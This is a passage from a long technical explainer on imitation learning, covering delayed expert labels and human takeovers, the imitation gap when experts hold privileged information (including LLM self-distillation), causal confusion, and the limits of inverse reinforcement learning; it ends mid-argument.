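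Prediction cannot help when a target appears without warning. For the first 100 or 133 milliseconds, the monkey's activity contained no information about which of the 16 targets had appeared, so a label pointing at the new target was wrong whatever point it started from. An engineer can leave out those moments, which make up 10–13% of the data for a one-second reach, and keep the remaining labels unshifted.

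Golub and colleagues studied skilled control through an interface that stayed fixed for many trials. T15's program refitted his decoder every few seconds during calibration, which gave him little time to learn how the cursor would respond. The cursor may have been further from where he believed it was, and a partial shift might have suited him better.

### Operating a robot over a slow connection

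Longer delays are harder to compensate for by prediction. Penco, Mouret and Ivaldi (2021), in *Prescient whole-body teleoperation of humanoid robots*, note that a delay of even a few hundred milliseconds can seriously disturb someone steering a remote robot. Operators typically respond by making a small movement, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving again. A policy cloned from such a session would learn the pauses too, even if it later ran on the robot itself with no delay.

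Penco and colleagues have a humanoid robot predict its operator's commands and carry them out before they arrive, so that the video reaching the operator matches what the operator is doing at that moment. The program first learns typical movements from a few demonstrations, recorded over a local network with almost no delay. In use, it needs about a second to recognise which movement the operator has begun, and then keeps adjusting its forecast. When the operator picked up a box, the average forecast error for the right hand's position along one axis fell from 2.1 cm after recognition to 0.8 cm halfway through the movement. With varying delays of up to 2 seconds, an operator could still reach for bottles and move boxes.

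Network delay between the operator and the robot makes the robot's log a questionable expert signal. If the operator suddenly does something unusual, the robot continues with the usual movement until the new commands arrive, and the log records that movement as the demonstration. A safer record would pair each of the operator's own commands with the image on the operator's display when the command was given. This removes the network delay from the training pairs even if its length is unknown, though the operator's reaction time remains.

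### Taking over too late

DAgger can make a person's controls feel slow even when the hardware is fast. While the learner drives, the person turns a steering wheel that may have no effect on the car. If the expert and learner share control, the car responds to only some of the person's movements. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people perceive this as lag and may change how they steer.

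In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive and takes over when the situation looks unsafe. During this takeover, called an *intervention*, the person has full control until they hand it back. HG-DAgger adds only the actions from these interventions to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a task in which a car had to weave between stationary cars. In simulation, DAgger's policy became erratic in later rounds, as the expert's share of control shrank. The team suspected that perceived lag had spoiled the labels but did not test this separately. In about a kilometre of driving in a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. That is too little driving to establish a difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger.

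HG-DAgger removes one delay but is vulnerable to another, because the expert takes over only after the learner has made a mistake. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. If the expert takes the wheel just before the car hits a tree, the data show how to miss the tree but not how to stay on the road, because the program discards everything the learner did before the takeover.

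People seem to wait for visible trouble before taking over. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and the robot was making less progress just before takeovers than at other times. The person's corrective action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of cases.

#### Penalising the moments before a takeover

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also use what the learner did before the supervisor took over. They train a function $Q(s,a)$ to be high for bad actions, and the policy picks the action with the lowest value. $Q$ is trained to be above a threshold for the last 15 steps before a takeover and below it for earlier steps, which the supervisor tolerated. During a takeover, it is trained to be lower for the supervisor's action than for any alternative.

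The team tested this on a model car a tenth of normal size, which had to learn a sharp right turn.

| Method | Steps under expert control before the car stopped colliding | Total steps | Jerkiness of final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behaviour cloning | not achieved with 1,680 | not achieved with 1,680 | 0.0090 |
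| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

With HG-DAgger, the car stopped colliding sooner than with the other method, but it kept weaving. HG-DAgger's policy had learned mostly from sharp recoveries, while the other policy had also learned from the smooth driving that nobody interrupted.

The 15 steps, about 3 metres of driving, matched how far ahead the car's planner looked and were not an estimate of reaction time. The team expected this look-ahead to be much longer than the driver's reaction, so the method assumes a fairly prompt supervisor. In simulation, the learner had too little to learn from when the supervisor hardly ever stepped in, while a supervisor who stepped in too readily spent more effort than necessary. In a racing game with an inconsistent simulated supervisor, the performance of both this method and HG-DAgger levelled off early.

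Treating a lack of intervention as approval is risky when people are slow to react. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also learns from the moments without interventions, by modelling when a person would step in. With any such method, a supervisor who takes two seconds to notice a mistake appears to approve of it during that time, unless the method allows for the delay.

#### Asking how late the takeover was

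Lengthening the penalty window would catch earlier mistakes but would also blame more harmless actions. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) instead try to learn which actions within a long window were at fault. They assume the supervisor takes over once recent errors add up to more than a tolerance $\alpha$. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher $\alpha$ and so takes over later.

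After each takeover, or once all the data have been collected, the supervisor reports $\alpha$ on a four-level scale. Level 1 means that the learner had made a minor mistake, and level 2 a significant one, such as one that would soon cause a crash. At level 3, only immediate action could prevent failure, and at level 4 it was too late to prevent it. The supervisor rates how serious the situation had become, which is easier to judge than the number of seconds since the first error.

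These reports allow comparisons between stretches of driving. A takeover at level 3 means that the errors in that stretch added up to more than the level 3 tolerance. A stretch at level 2 with no takeover had errors below the level 2 tolerance, which is lower, so the first stretch must have been worse. A stretch with a takeover at level 1 cannot be ranked against an uninterrupted stretch at level 3, because the supervisor might have interrupted the second one too if they had been paying more attention.

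A network then learns a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action from many such pairs. If $C_i$ is the sum of the costs over stretch $i$, the modelled probability that stretch $i$ is worse than stretch $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ worse than } j)=\frac{e^{C_i}}{e^{C_i}+e^{C_j}}$$

Comparisons alone don't determine the costs well, so the program also adds random errors to the supervisor's actions and trains the network to give each altered action a cost equal to the size of its error. The final policy copies the supervisor where there are recorded actions and keeps the learned cost low everywhere.

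The main tests used human supervisors in a driving simulator. A run counted as a failure if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. Two of the comparison methods also learned a cost function. One used the added errors and people's direct comparisons of pairs of stretches of driving, while the other used only the added errors.

| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failures | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failures | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failures |
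|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 928 | 34% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 51.3% | 39.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61.2% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 44.9% |
| Spencer and colleagues | 130 | 100% | 61.0% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 43.8% |
| Direct comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65.4% | 31.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| Added errors only | 381 | 84% | 56.3% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |

The advantage is large on the highway, where the team collected over 2,200 interventions, and small at the intersection, where other cars often blocked the road. Part of the highway result comes from extra unsupervised runs, in which the program automatically assigned level 4 to every failure. Without those runs, the failure rate was 50%. When the program used the level planned for each run instead of the supervisor's reported level, the failure rate was 58%, still well below the other methods. Without the added errors, it rose to 99%.

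A further experiment isolates the effect of delay. A simulated humanoid is too difficult for a person to control, so the supervisor was a program whose tolerance the team could set exactly. With equal amounts of data, HG-DAgger achieved an average reward of 4,165 from prompt takeovers, 3,714 from moderately late ones and 3,343 from very late ones. The new method averaged 3,863 from the very late takeovers, recovering about 60% of the reward lost to the delay. A real supervisor's reports would be less exact than the program's.

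### Spreading a rating over earlier actions

People can also train a machine by rating its behaviour, and ratings come late for the same reasons as takeovers. TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, trains a model to predict how a human trainer would rate each action. When the trainer presses a button, the program divides the rating among recent actions according to how likely each was to have prompted it. If $f$ is the probability density of the trainer's delay, an action that lasted from time $t_a$ to $t_b$ receives this share of a rating given at time $t_h$:

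$$\int_{t_h-t_b}^{t_h-t_a} f(x)\,dx$$

Suppose the delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, and the learner chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds. The actions that began 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 seconds before the button press then each get a third of the rating. The trainer usually meant at most one of them. Over many ratings, the intended action recurs while the actions around it vary, so its average rating stands out. This averaging fails if a harmless action always comes just before a harmful one. For example, a car that signals before every bad lane change could learn to avoid signalling. A fixed penalty window has the same weakness.

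Liotet calls a delay *anonymous* if the learner isn't given its length. Without the length, the learner can't match each reward to the action that earned it. TAMER handles a case between known and anonymous delays, where the program has the distribution of the trainer's delays but not the length of any particular one.

### When the learner sees late

An expert who responds instantly can be a poor example for a learner with old observations. Suppose the expert corrects a cursor's deviations at a rate of 12 per second, moving it back at 12 cm per second when it is 1 cm off. Without delay, this quickly brings the cursor back. If the learner applies the same rule to positions that are 150 milliseconds old, it keeps correcting after the deviation has gone, and the cursor swings to the other side. The swings grow when the rate times the delay exceeds $\pi/2$, about 1.57, and here the product is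 12 × 0.15 = 1.8.

In *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022) train the learner to predict what the expert would do now. Their method, DIDA, gives the learner the state from $\Delta$ steps ago and all the actions it has taken since. The monkeys seem to have used the same kinds of information to predict the cursor's position. The learner trains in an environment without delay, such as a simulator, so the expert can choose an action for the current state while the learner sees only the old one. The rest of the procedure is the same as in DAgger.

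Several current states may be compatible with what the learner knows, so policy averaging occurs again, now over the states that the delay has hidden. If the environment is fully predictable, the old state and the later actions determine the current state, and nothing remains to average. Otherwise, Liotet and colleagues prove that the loss in long-run reward is at most

$$\frac{2\,\Delta\,L_T\,L_Q\,L_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

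Here $L_T$ limits how far the state can move in one step, $L_\pi$ how sharply the expert's actions change between similar states, and $L_Q$ how much a small change in action affects the reward. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The bound grows in proportion to the delay. It implies that an expert whose actions change smoothly may be a better teacher than a slightly more skilful one that reacts abruptly.

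With a delay of five steps, DIDA learned faster than the other methods on four simulated robots, and faster than all but one on a pendulum-balancing task. It still did much worse than the undelayed expert on two of the robots, but slightly better on another, possibly because each run began with random actions that happened to give that robot some speed. DIDA also requires a known, constant delay, although Liotet later extends the analysis to random delays.

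### What each remedy requires

The remedies differ in how much someone must know about the delay, and in what goes wrong if they misjudge it.

| Remedy | What one must know about the delay | Result of a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting all labels by a fixed time | Its length, and that the expert does not predict | Labels belong to the wrong moment |
| Labels from the believed position | The visual delay and how the user expects the device to respond | Labels start from the wrong place |
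| HG-DAgger | That takeovers are prompt | The learner sees recoveries but not prevention |
| Fixed penalty window | How far back the mistake can lie | Mistakes escape, or harmless actions get the blame |
| TAMER | How the delays are distributed | Ratings go to neighbouring actions |
| Segment comparisons | Roughly how far things had gone at each takeover | Some comparisons point the wrong way |
| DIDA | Its exact, constant length | The learner acts for the wrong moment |

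Methods that need to know the exact length of the delay suit machines better than people, because a supervisor's delay varies with their attention, while a camera's may hardly vary. If a person's delay varies by 50 milliseconds around its average, shifting the labels by the average still leaves a typical error of 1 cm for a cursor moving at 20 cm per second.

Engineers can measure a delay by introducing a sudden change and timing the response, as Golub and colleagues did with each new target. They could time supervisors' responses in the same way by inserting harmless mistakes in a simulator. But a car that slowly drifts out of its lane makes no sudden mistake to measure from, and Zhu and colleagues found that supervisors sometimes noticed a problem developing and waited to see whether the learner would recover. For gradual errors, a rough report of how bad the error had become is therefore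 more useful than an estimate of the delay in seconds.

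## What happens when the expert and the learner see different things?

An expert may see events sooner than the learner, and may also know the map, the location of an object or the answer to a question. *Privileged information* is anything the expert uses that the learner won't have when it acts. Engineers often supply it deliberately, because a planning program that reads a simulator's internal state is much easier to write than one that works from camera images. The *imitation gap* is the performance a learner loses by copying such an expert, and it can be large even if the expert never makes a mistake.

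### The poisoned doors

Weihs and colleagues demonstrate this with a game they call "poisoned doors". In the four-door version, the first door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which is the same in every round. The other three doors open without a code. One of them gives a reward of 2, the other two give −2 each, and their positions change at random from round to round. The expert knows the positions, so it always opens the door that gives 2.

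The learner doesn't know them. In its data the expert opens each of the three doors equally often, and because imitation averages over whatever the learner cannot observe, the best imitator picks one of the three at random. On average it earns

$$\frac{2-2-2}{3}=-\frac{2}{3}$$

A learner acting on its own knowledge would enter the code on the first door and earn 1. With $N$ doors, the imitator averages $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, which approaches $-2$ as $N$ grows. The expert still earns 2, and a learner that enters the code still earns 1.

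The mismatch is zero here, so all of the loss is copying error. Neither more recordings nor DAgger would reduce it, because the expert would still answer every query by saying to open the good door.

Engineers often clone an expert first and then let the learner improve by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). In this game, cloning makes the second stage harder. The expert never opens the first door, so no demonstration contains the code. The learner would have to unlearn its preference for the other doors and then guess the code. With a six-digit code, a random guess would be right one time in a million.

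### Experts who know the answer don't search for it

Sometimes a learner could find the information it lacks, but the expert already has that information and so never demonstrates how to find it. In Weihs and colleagues' lighthouse example, a goal is at one end of a corridor, equally often the left and the right. The learner starts in the middle and can see only a short way in each direction. It should walk to one end and, if the goal isn't there, turn round and walk to the other. The expert knows where the goal is and heads straight for it, so a learner that imitates the expert steps left or right at random until an end comes into view.

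The imitator is very slow. If each end is 10 squares away and the learner can see 1 square ahead, the expert needs 10 steps and a sensible searcher needs 19 on average. The imitator needs 91 on average, because it wanders for an average of 81 steps before it sees an end.

In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert and the learner could see. Learners did nearly as well as possible when the expert saw exactly as far as they did, and much worse when the expert saw even slightly further. But the largest differences in vision did not always produce the worst learners.

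### When a better-informed expert does no harm

In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) give a condition under which there is no imitation gap:

$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

Here $a^T$ is the expert's action, $o^T$ is what the expert observes and $o^S$ is what the learner observes. The condition means that, given $o^S$, the expert's action does not depend on anything else. The expert may know far more than the learner, as long as the extra knowledge doesn't change the expert's action. For a cursor decoder, the condition holds only as far as the neural activity reveals the direction to the target.

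The condition rarely holds exactly, but a learner that can nearly work out the full situation loses little. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure this with $\varepsilon_h$, the probability that the learner's best guess about the situation at step $h$ is wrong. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, and the learner judges the probabilities correctly, copying the expert costs it at most

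$$2\sum_{h}\varepsilon_h$$

With a 0.1% chance of a wrong guess at each of 100 steps, the loss is at most 0.2.

Song and colleagues compared copying a fully informed expert with reinforcement learning on simulated walking bodies, where the learner received the last three camera images. Copying did less well against reinforcement learning as the team added random noise to the motors, which makes the body's state harder to work out. The expert that performed best at the task was not always the best one to copy. Experts trained with extra motor noise could produce better learners, probably because their actions changed more smoothly between similar states.

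### Copying only what the learner can predict

ADVISOR, Weihs and colleagues' own remedy, uses imitation where the learner can predict the expert and reinforcement learning elsewhere. A second output of the network, the auxiliary policy, trains purely by imitation. If $d(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's in situation $s$, the imitation loss gets the weight

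$$w(s)=e^{-\alpha\,d(s)}$$

and the reward-based loss gets $1-w(s)$. At the poisoned doors, the auxiliary policy gives each of the three doors a probability of one third, while the expert is certain of one. The divergence is then $\log 3$ and the weight is $3^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 4$, imitation counts for only 1/81 of the loss, so the learner trains almost entirely on reward.

In tests on this game, imitation alone earned an average reward of $-0.59$, reinforcement learning alone earned 0, and the best of several standard combinations of the two earned $-0.17$. ADVISOR earned 1, the most that a learner without the expert's knowledge can expect.

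The advantage was smaller on more realistic tasks. When a simulated robot had to reach a given point in a home, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the robot had to find a certain type of object, reinforcement learning ended with a slightly higher success rate, 32% to ADVISOR's 30%, although ADVISOR had been well ahead after a tenth of the training.

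ADVISOR also worked when the expert gave random advice near the goal, because the auxiliary policy could not predict that advice. A consistent error would be harder to catch, since the auxiliary policy would learn to predict it and the weight on imitation would stay high. ADVISOR also needs a reward, and many people use imitation because they can't write one down.

### Adding beliefs about the cost of finding out

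Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, present a method that does not need an observed reward. In one of their examples, a robot learns to pick fruit from demonstrations by people, who can feel whether a fruit is ripe. The robot has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure, it should turn the fruit round and look at the other side, but the people never demonstrate this.

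The method first infers from the demonstrations which outcomes the expert values. This doesn't determine the penalty for an action the expert never took, so the engineer supplies a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about that penalty before seeing any evidence. The program then computes the policy with the best expected result, given the uncertainty about the rewards and the hidden situation.

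In a simple test case, one door hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The learner can first listen to find out where the tiger is, for a penalty of 1. The expert already knows, so it never listens. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, a learner that copies the expert's apparently random choice of door earns $-45$ on average, and one that listens first earns 9. The prior need not be accurate here, because listening once is better than opening a door at random as long as the penalty for listening is less than 55.

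The method may work less well on other tasks. Vuorio and colleagues also assume a simulator with realistic odds for each hidden situation, and a known list of features from which the program can calculate the reward. In their experiments, the learner explored when there was an imitation gap and imitated the expert when there was none.

### Changing the expert

The expert is often a program, so engineers can change what information it uses. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) did this by hand in *LEAD* for a planner that drives in a simulator. The original planner braked for pedestrians who were not visible to the learner's cameras and used the exact speed of every other car. The new version ignores road users outside the learner's view, brakes near visible hazards even without an exact prediction of a collision, and slows down at night and in heavy rain.

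The planner's own driving score stayed the same, but the same learner, with the same amount of data, improved its score from 22.5 to 34.1 on a test with long routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on one with short routes. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each traffic violation. Measuring only how well the expert drives would not have revealed this improvement. Nguyen and colleagues also narrowed the difference between what the expert and the learner see by giving the learner three points along its route instead of one, which added a further 1.4 points on the long routes.

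#### Using a secret without revealing it

With language models, a written instruction can limit what the expert reveals. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, propose LEAP, in which a small model attempts a task and a larger one corrects its reasoning and actions, as in DAgger. The larger model knows the solution but is instructed not to give it away. For example, if it knows that the phone is on desk 1, it can write that phones are often on desks, so desks are worth checking first.

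After $N$ rounds, at least one of the learner's policies $\pi$ satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T}\;\ge\;\frac{J(\pi^E)}{T}-H\,(\epsilon+\gamma_N)$$

where $J$ is total reward over $T$ steps, $\pi^E$ is the expert, $\gamma_N$ is the average regret and $H$ reflects how hard it is to recover from mistakes. The number $\epsilon$ measures how far the expert's actions are from those of the best policy available to the learner. Hidden information makes the expert better, which raises the first term, but it can also increase $\epsilon$.

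Choudhury and Sodhi tested this trade-off in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with five versions of the instructions. The learner's success rate started at 65.7%. After one round, it rose to 73.1% with the expert that used the least hidden information and to 91% with one that used a moderate amount. It fell to 5.2% with the expert that used the hidden information most freely.

The final learner succeeded on 91.8% of tasks, while the larger model succeeded on 65.7% without the hidden information. The learner also outscored the larger model on web shopping, 61.8 to 58.4, but only matched it on command-line tasks. In ALFWorld, the small model did equally well when its teacher was a copy of itself with the hidden information, so most of the benefit came from that information.

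Averaging may even have helped in this game. Over many tasks, the learner finds out where objects usually are from corrections that point towards the right place. Going to the most likely place is a good way to search. A wrong guess wastes only a few steps, whereas at the poisoned doors it carries a penalty of 2.

#### Training the expert to be imitable

Mammadov and colleagues train the expert from the start to use only what the learner can also observe. Their method, RAIL, has two encoder networks, one that turns the expert's observations into a short list of numbers and one that does the same for the learner's. Training makes the two encoders' lists similar when they come from the same moment and different when they come from different moments. Information that only the expert has cannot help with this matching, so the encoders tend to drop it. A policy learns from the expert's lists by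 reinforcement learning, and the same policy then runs on the learner's lists when it is used.

The reward must not influence the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let it, the encoders began to pass on information that only the expert had, and the learner's success rate on one task fell from 100% to 28%.

The table gives the learner's success rates on three tasks. In Corners, only the expert knows which of four corners is the target. In TunnelVision, the expert sees all the neighbouring squares, but the learner sees only those in front of it and has to turn to see the others. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. SITT is an earlier method that penalises the expert for actions the learner finds hard to copy.

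| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| SITT | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning without an expert | 100% | 100% | 78% |

When the learner received the same information as the expert, the other imitation methods came close to the expert on every task, so unequal information explains their failures. On the two simpler tasks, the learner would have done just as well without an expert (last row).

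RAIL needs a reward to train the expert, as well as matching observations from the expert and the learner at every moment, and it isn't guaranteed to close the gap. It also can't retrain a human expert, but engineers could show a human demonstrator only the learner's camera feed.

### Teachers that hold the solution

By 2026, the imitation gap had become a common concern in training language models, because many developers were using a model with access to the solution to teach a copy without it. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in a model's answers to mathematics problems. The model averaged 182.5 of these words per answer without help and 8.8 when given the full solution.

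Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the unaided answers lowered its score on a mathematics competition slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the answers written with the solution at hand lowered it to 20.2%. Every training answer was correct, but the second set contained little of the doubting and checking that a model needs when it doesn't have the solution.

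Models that answer questions about images can stop searching the image for relevant details. In *Look Before You LEAP*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined four published models whose teachers had seen an enlarged view of the relevant detail. The original model used its zoom tool on every question, but the trained models used it on only 7% to 59% of questions. They also answered "yes" to false claims about images 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the original.

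The teacher's enlarged view is part of the learner's own image, so the learner can recover the missing information by zooming in. Dai and colleagues therefore reward the learner for zooming in on the right region. (Their method is also called LEAP but is unrelated to Choudhury and Sodhi's.) The smaller of their two models kept using the zoom tool on 87% of questions, and its average score on six tests was 5.5 points higher than with the earlier form of training.

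Other remedies resemble those from robotics. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes one method that ignores the teacher wherever the teacher's predictions differ too much from the learner's, an idea close to ADVISOR's. Another gives the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the answer itself.

### Copying a by-product of the expert's action

A learner can also fail because it sees too much. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is a nearly perfect sign that the driver is braking, so a cloned policy may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, that policy fails to brake because the light comes on only once the car is braking. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to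 learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead.

In *causal confusion*, the learner treats a by-product of the expert's action as the cause of that action. Learners are especially likely to rely on the expert's previous action. If a driver changes action in only 2% of recorded frames, the rule "repeat the previous action" is right 98% of the time, but a learner that follows it will never change its action when it drives.

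The confused policy scores better on an ordinary validation test. When De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the screen of the video game Pong, the cloned policy predicted the expert's actions better on new recordings but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by other researchers, in which policies given the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than policies without it. When driving, the policies given the path covered 46% less distance and had about twice as many collisions.

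Their remedy is to find the inputs that influence the expert. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes, or 1,024 for ten inputs. They train a single network with random inputs hidden, so it learns a policy for every set at once. To choose among these policies, they either query the expert in situations where the policies give different actions, or run the policies and compare their rewards. This took far fewer expert queries than DAgger.

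Later methods give up some generality to avoid such trials. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses only recordings to address policies that repeat the previous action, but it requires knowing in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue. *GABRIL* (2025) directs the policy's attention to what matters by using records of where human demonstrators looked.

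#### Causal confusion in 2026

The problem remains unsolved. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. They say that querying the expert, as DAgger does, is a general remedy but a burdensome one, and that otherwise each form of the problem has needed its own fix. Some researchers dispute the diagnosis and blame covariate shift instead.

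Guo and colleagues describe a new form of this problem in small networks that correct a large robot model. When a person takes over, the network learns the difference $a_h-a_b$ between the person's action and the model's. If the network also receives $a_b$ as an input, it can simply copy it into the $-a_b$ term, which cancels the large model's action. It then has to learn the person's whole action from a few takeovers. The team therefore withholds $a_b$ from the network. With two hours of human data, this raised a real robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10% to 53%.

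Their proof doesn't fully explain why the fix works. If the large model always gives the same action for the same images, a powerful enough correcting network could work out $a_b$ from the images and cancel it anyway. The benefit may therefore depend on the correcting network being too small to do so.

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a drone to fly through simulated forests. On held-out recordings, the cloned policy's typical error was only 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. To find out why, Lee swapped its inputs one at a time. Exchanging the previous command for one from another moment typically changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while exchanging the image or the goal changed it by 0.01. Removing the misleading previous command from the inputs did not help, as the policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

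DAgger raised the success rate to 21%, but further rounds did not raise it further, and the policies still copied the last command on the expert's recordings. An imitation gap may have contributed, since the expert was a planner with privileged information, whereas the drone's camera covered only 73 degrees. The trained policies flew in a direction where the camera gave no usable view in roughly a quarter to a third of their decisions, compared with 4% for the expert. When Lee added a separate safety program that remembered obstacles for 15 seconds, the success rate rose to 52%.

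## Can a learner work out the intention behind an imperfect expert signal?

A cloned policy reproduces an expert's mistakes along with the expert's skill. If the learner could work out what the expert was trying to achieve, it could pursue the same goal without the mistakes, even in situations nobody has demonstrated. *Inverse reinforcement learning* attempts this by searching for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it.

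### From behaviour to reward

The search requires a *behavioural model*, a rule for how a person with a given reward would act. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three common ones. The simplest is optimality, which assumes that people always take the best action. *Boltzmann rationality* assumes that they take better actions more often:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

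The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably they choose good actions. They choose at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always take the best action when it is very high. The third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for being unpredictable.

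Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, which is $e^1$, so $\beta$ times the difference in value must be 1. If $\beta$ is 1, tea is worth 1 more than coffee, and if $\beta$ is 2, it is worth 0.5 more. Tea has the higher value in both cases, but the choices cannot determine $\beta$ and the size of the difference separately.

With a larger dataset, a program typically searches for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. This minimises the same log loss as behaviour cloning, but the adjustable parameters describe a reward instead of a policy.

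Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random slips that are less likely the more reward they lose. But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model could predict very well when this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they value, so accurate predictions of behaviour are not enough to validate an inferred reward.

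### A walk to a closed café

False beliefs cause a similar problem. Suppose Maya can take either of two streets to a sandwich shop, and the longer one passes a café that closed last week. An observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that she likes walking down the longer street, a 30% chance that she likes the café, and a 60% chance that she cares about neither. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the extra distance reduces her reward by 2 units, while the street or the café adds 4 units if she likes it. She then has an 88% chance of taking the longer street if she expects to find something she likes there, and a 12% chance otherwise.

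On Monday she takes the longer street. If the observer assumes she knew the café had closed, a liking for the café can't explain her choice, so the observer concludes that she may well like that street. If the observer allows a 50% chance that she didn't know, a liking for the café becomes the better explanation. On Tuesday, when she certainly knows the café has closed, she takes the short street.

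| | Assuming she knew: likes street | Assuming she knew: likes café | Allowing ignorance: likes street | Allowing ignorance: likes café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| After Monday | 45% | 18% | 28% | 48% |
| After Tuesday | 10% | 30% | 5% | 64% |

Under the first assumption, the evidence from the two days cancels out and the observer learns nothing. Under the second, Tuesday's choice makes it more likely that Maya wanted the café. An assistant acting on Monday's data would suggest a scenic walk in the first case and another café in the second.

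Evans and colleagues' version has a closed noodle shop on the way to a vegetarian café. Their program infers a person's preferences, beliefs, randomness and susceptibility to temptation together. To model temptation, it multiplies a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. If each step is a day and $k$ is 1, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. Such a person may set out for the vegetarian café but give in to temptation at a doughnut shop on the way.

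In one test, a character went to a doughnut shop on two trips and to the vegetarian café on a third, taking a detour that avoided a doughnut shop. The program gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the vegetarian café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so they may have been evenly split. Because the character was imaginary, the test can show whether the program reasons as people do, but not whether either was right.

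### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Allowing for more kinds of expert error makes the inference more realistic, but it gives each action more possible explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if the errors are unrestricted, any behaviour is compatible with every possible reward.

They call any rule that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. If a person has planner $p$ and reward $R$, their policy is $\pi = p(R)$. The observer sees only $\pi$ and has to split it into its two parts. Suppose $p$ is fully rational and always picks the action with the most reward. Let $-p$ be the anti-rational planner, which always picks the action with the least. Then

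$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A woman who buys tea every day may like tea and choose well, or she may hate tea and always choose what she hates most. Both explanations predict the same action in every situation, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The same ambiguity arises for a planner $p$ with ordinary human biases. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then $-p$ with reward $-R$ behaves exactly like $p$ with reward $R$. A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy $\pi$ is compatible with every possible reward.

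Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder ambiguity even when the behavioural model is right. If nobody ever offers the woman coffee, her behaviour doesn't show how much she likes it, but offering her coffee would help. By contrast, observing her in new situations can't distinguish the rational explanation of her behaviour from the anti-rational one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue against the natural response of preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Their argument has four steps.

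1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
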